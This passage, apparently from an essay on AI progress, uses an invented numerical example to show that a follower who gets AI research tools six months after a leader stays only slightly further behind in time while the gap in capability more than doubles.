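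Followers get the tools later, however, and usually have fewer chips for the experiments that the tools suggest. In an invented example that isolates the effect of the delay, a leader and a follower both improve by 14 points a year, and the follower is four months, or 4.7 points, behind. AI tools double the leader's pace at once and the follower's six months later. In those six months the leader gains 14 points and the follower seven, so the gap grows to 11.7 points. After that both improve by 28 points a year, so the follower is five months behind, only one month more than before, although the gap in capability has more than doubled.

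If the leader's pace kept doubling every six months and the follower always got each improvement six months later, the lag would settle at just under six months, but the gap in capability would keep growing as long as the doublings continued.
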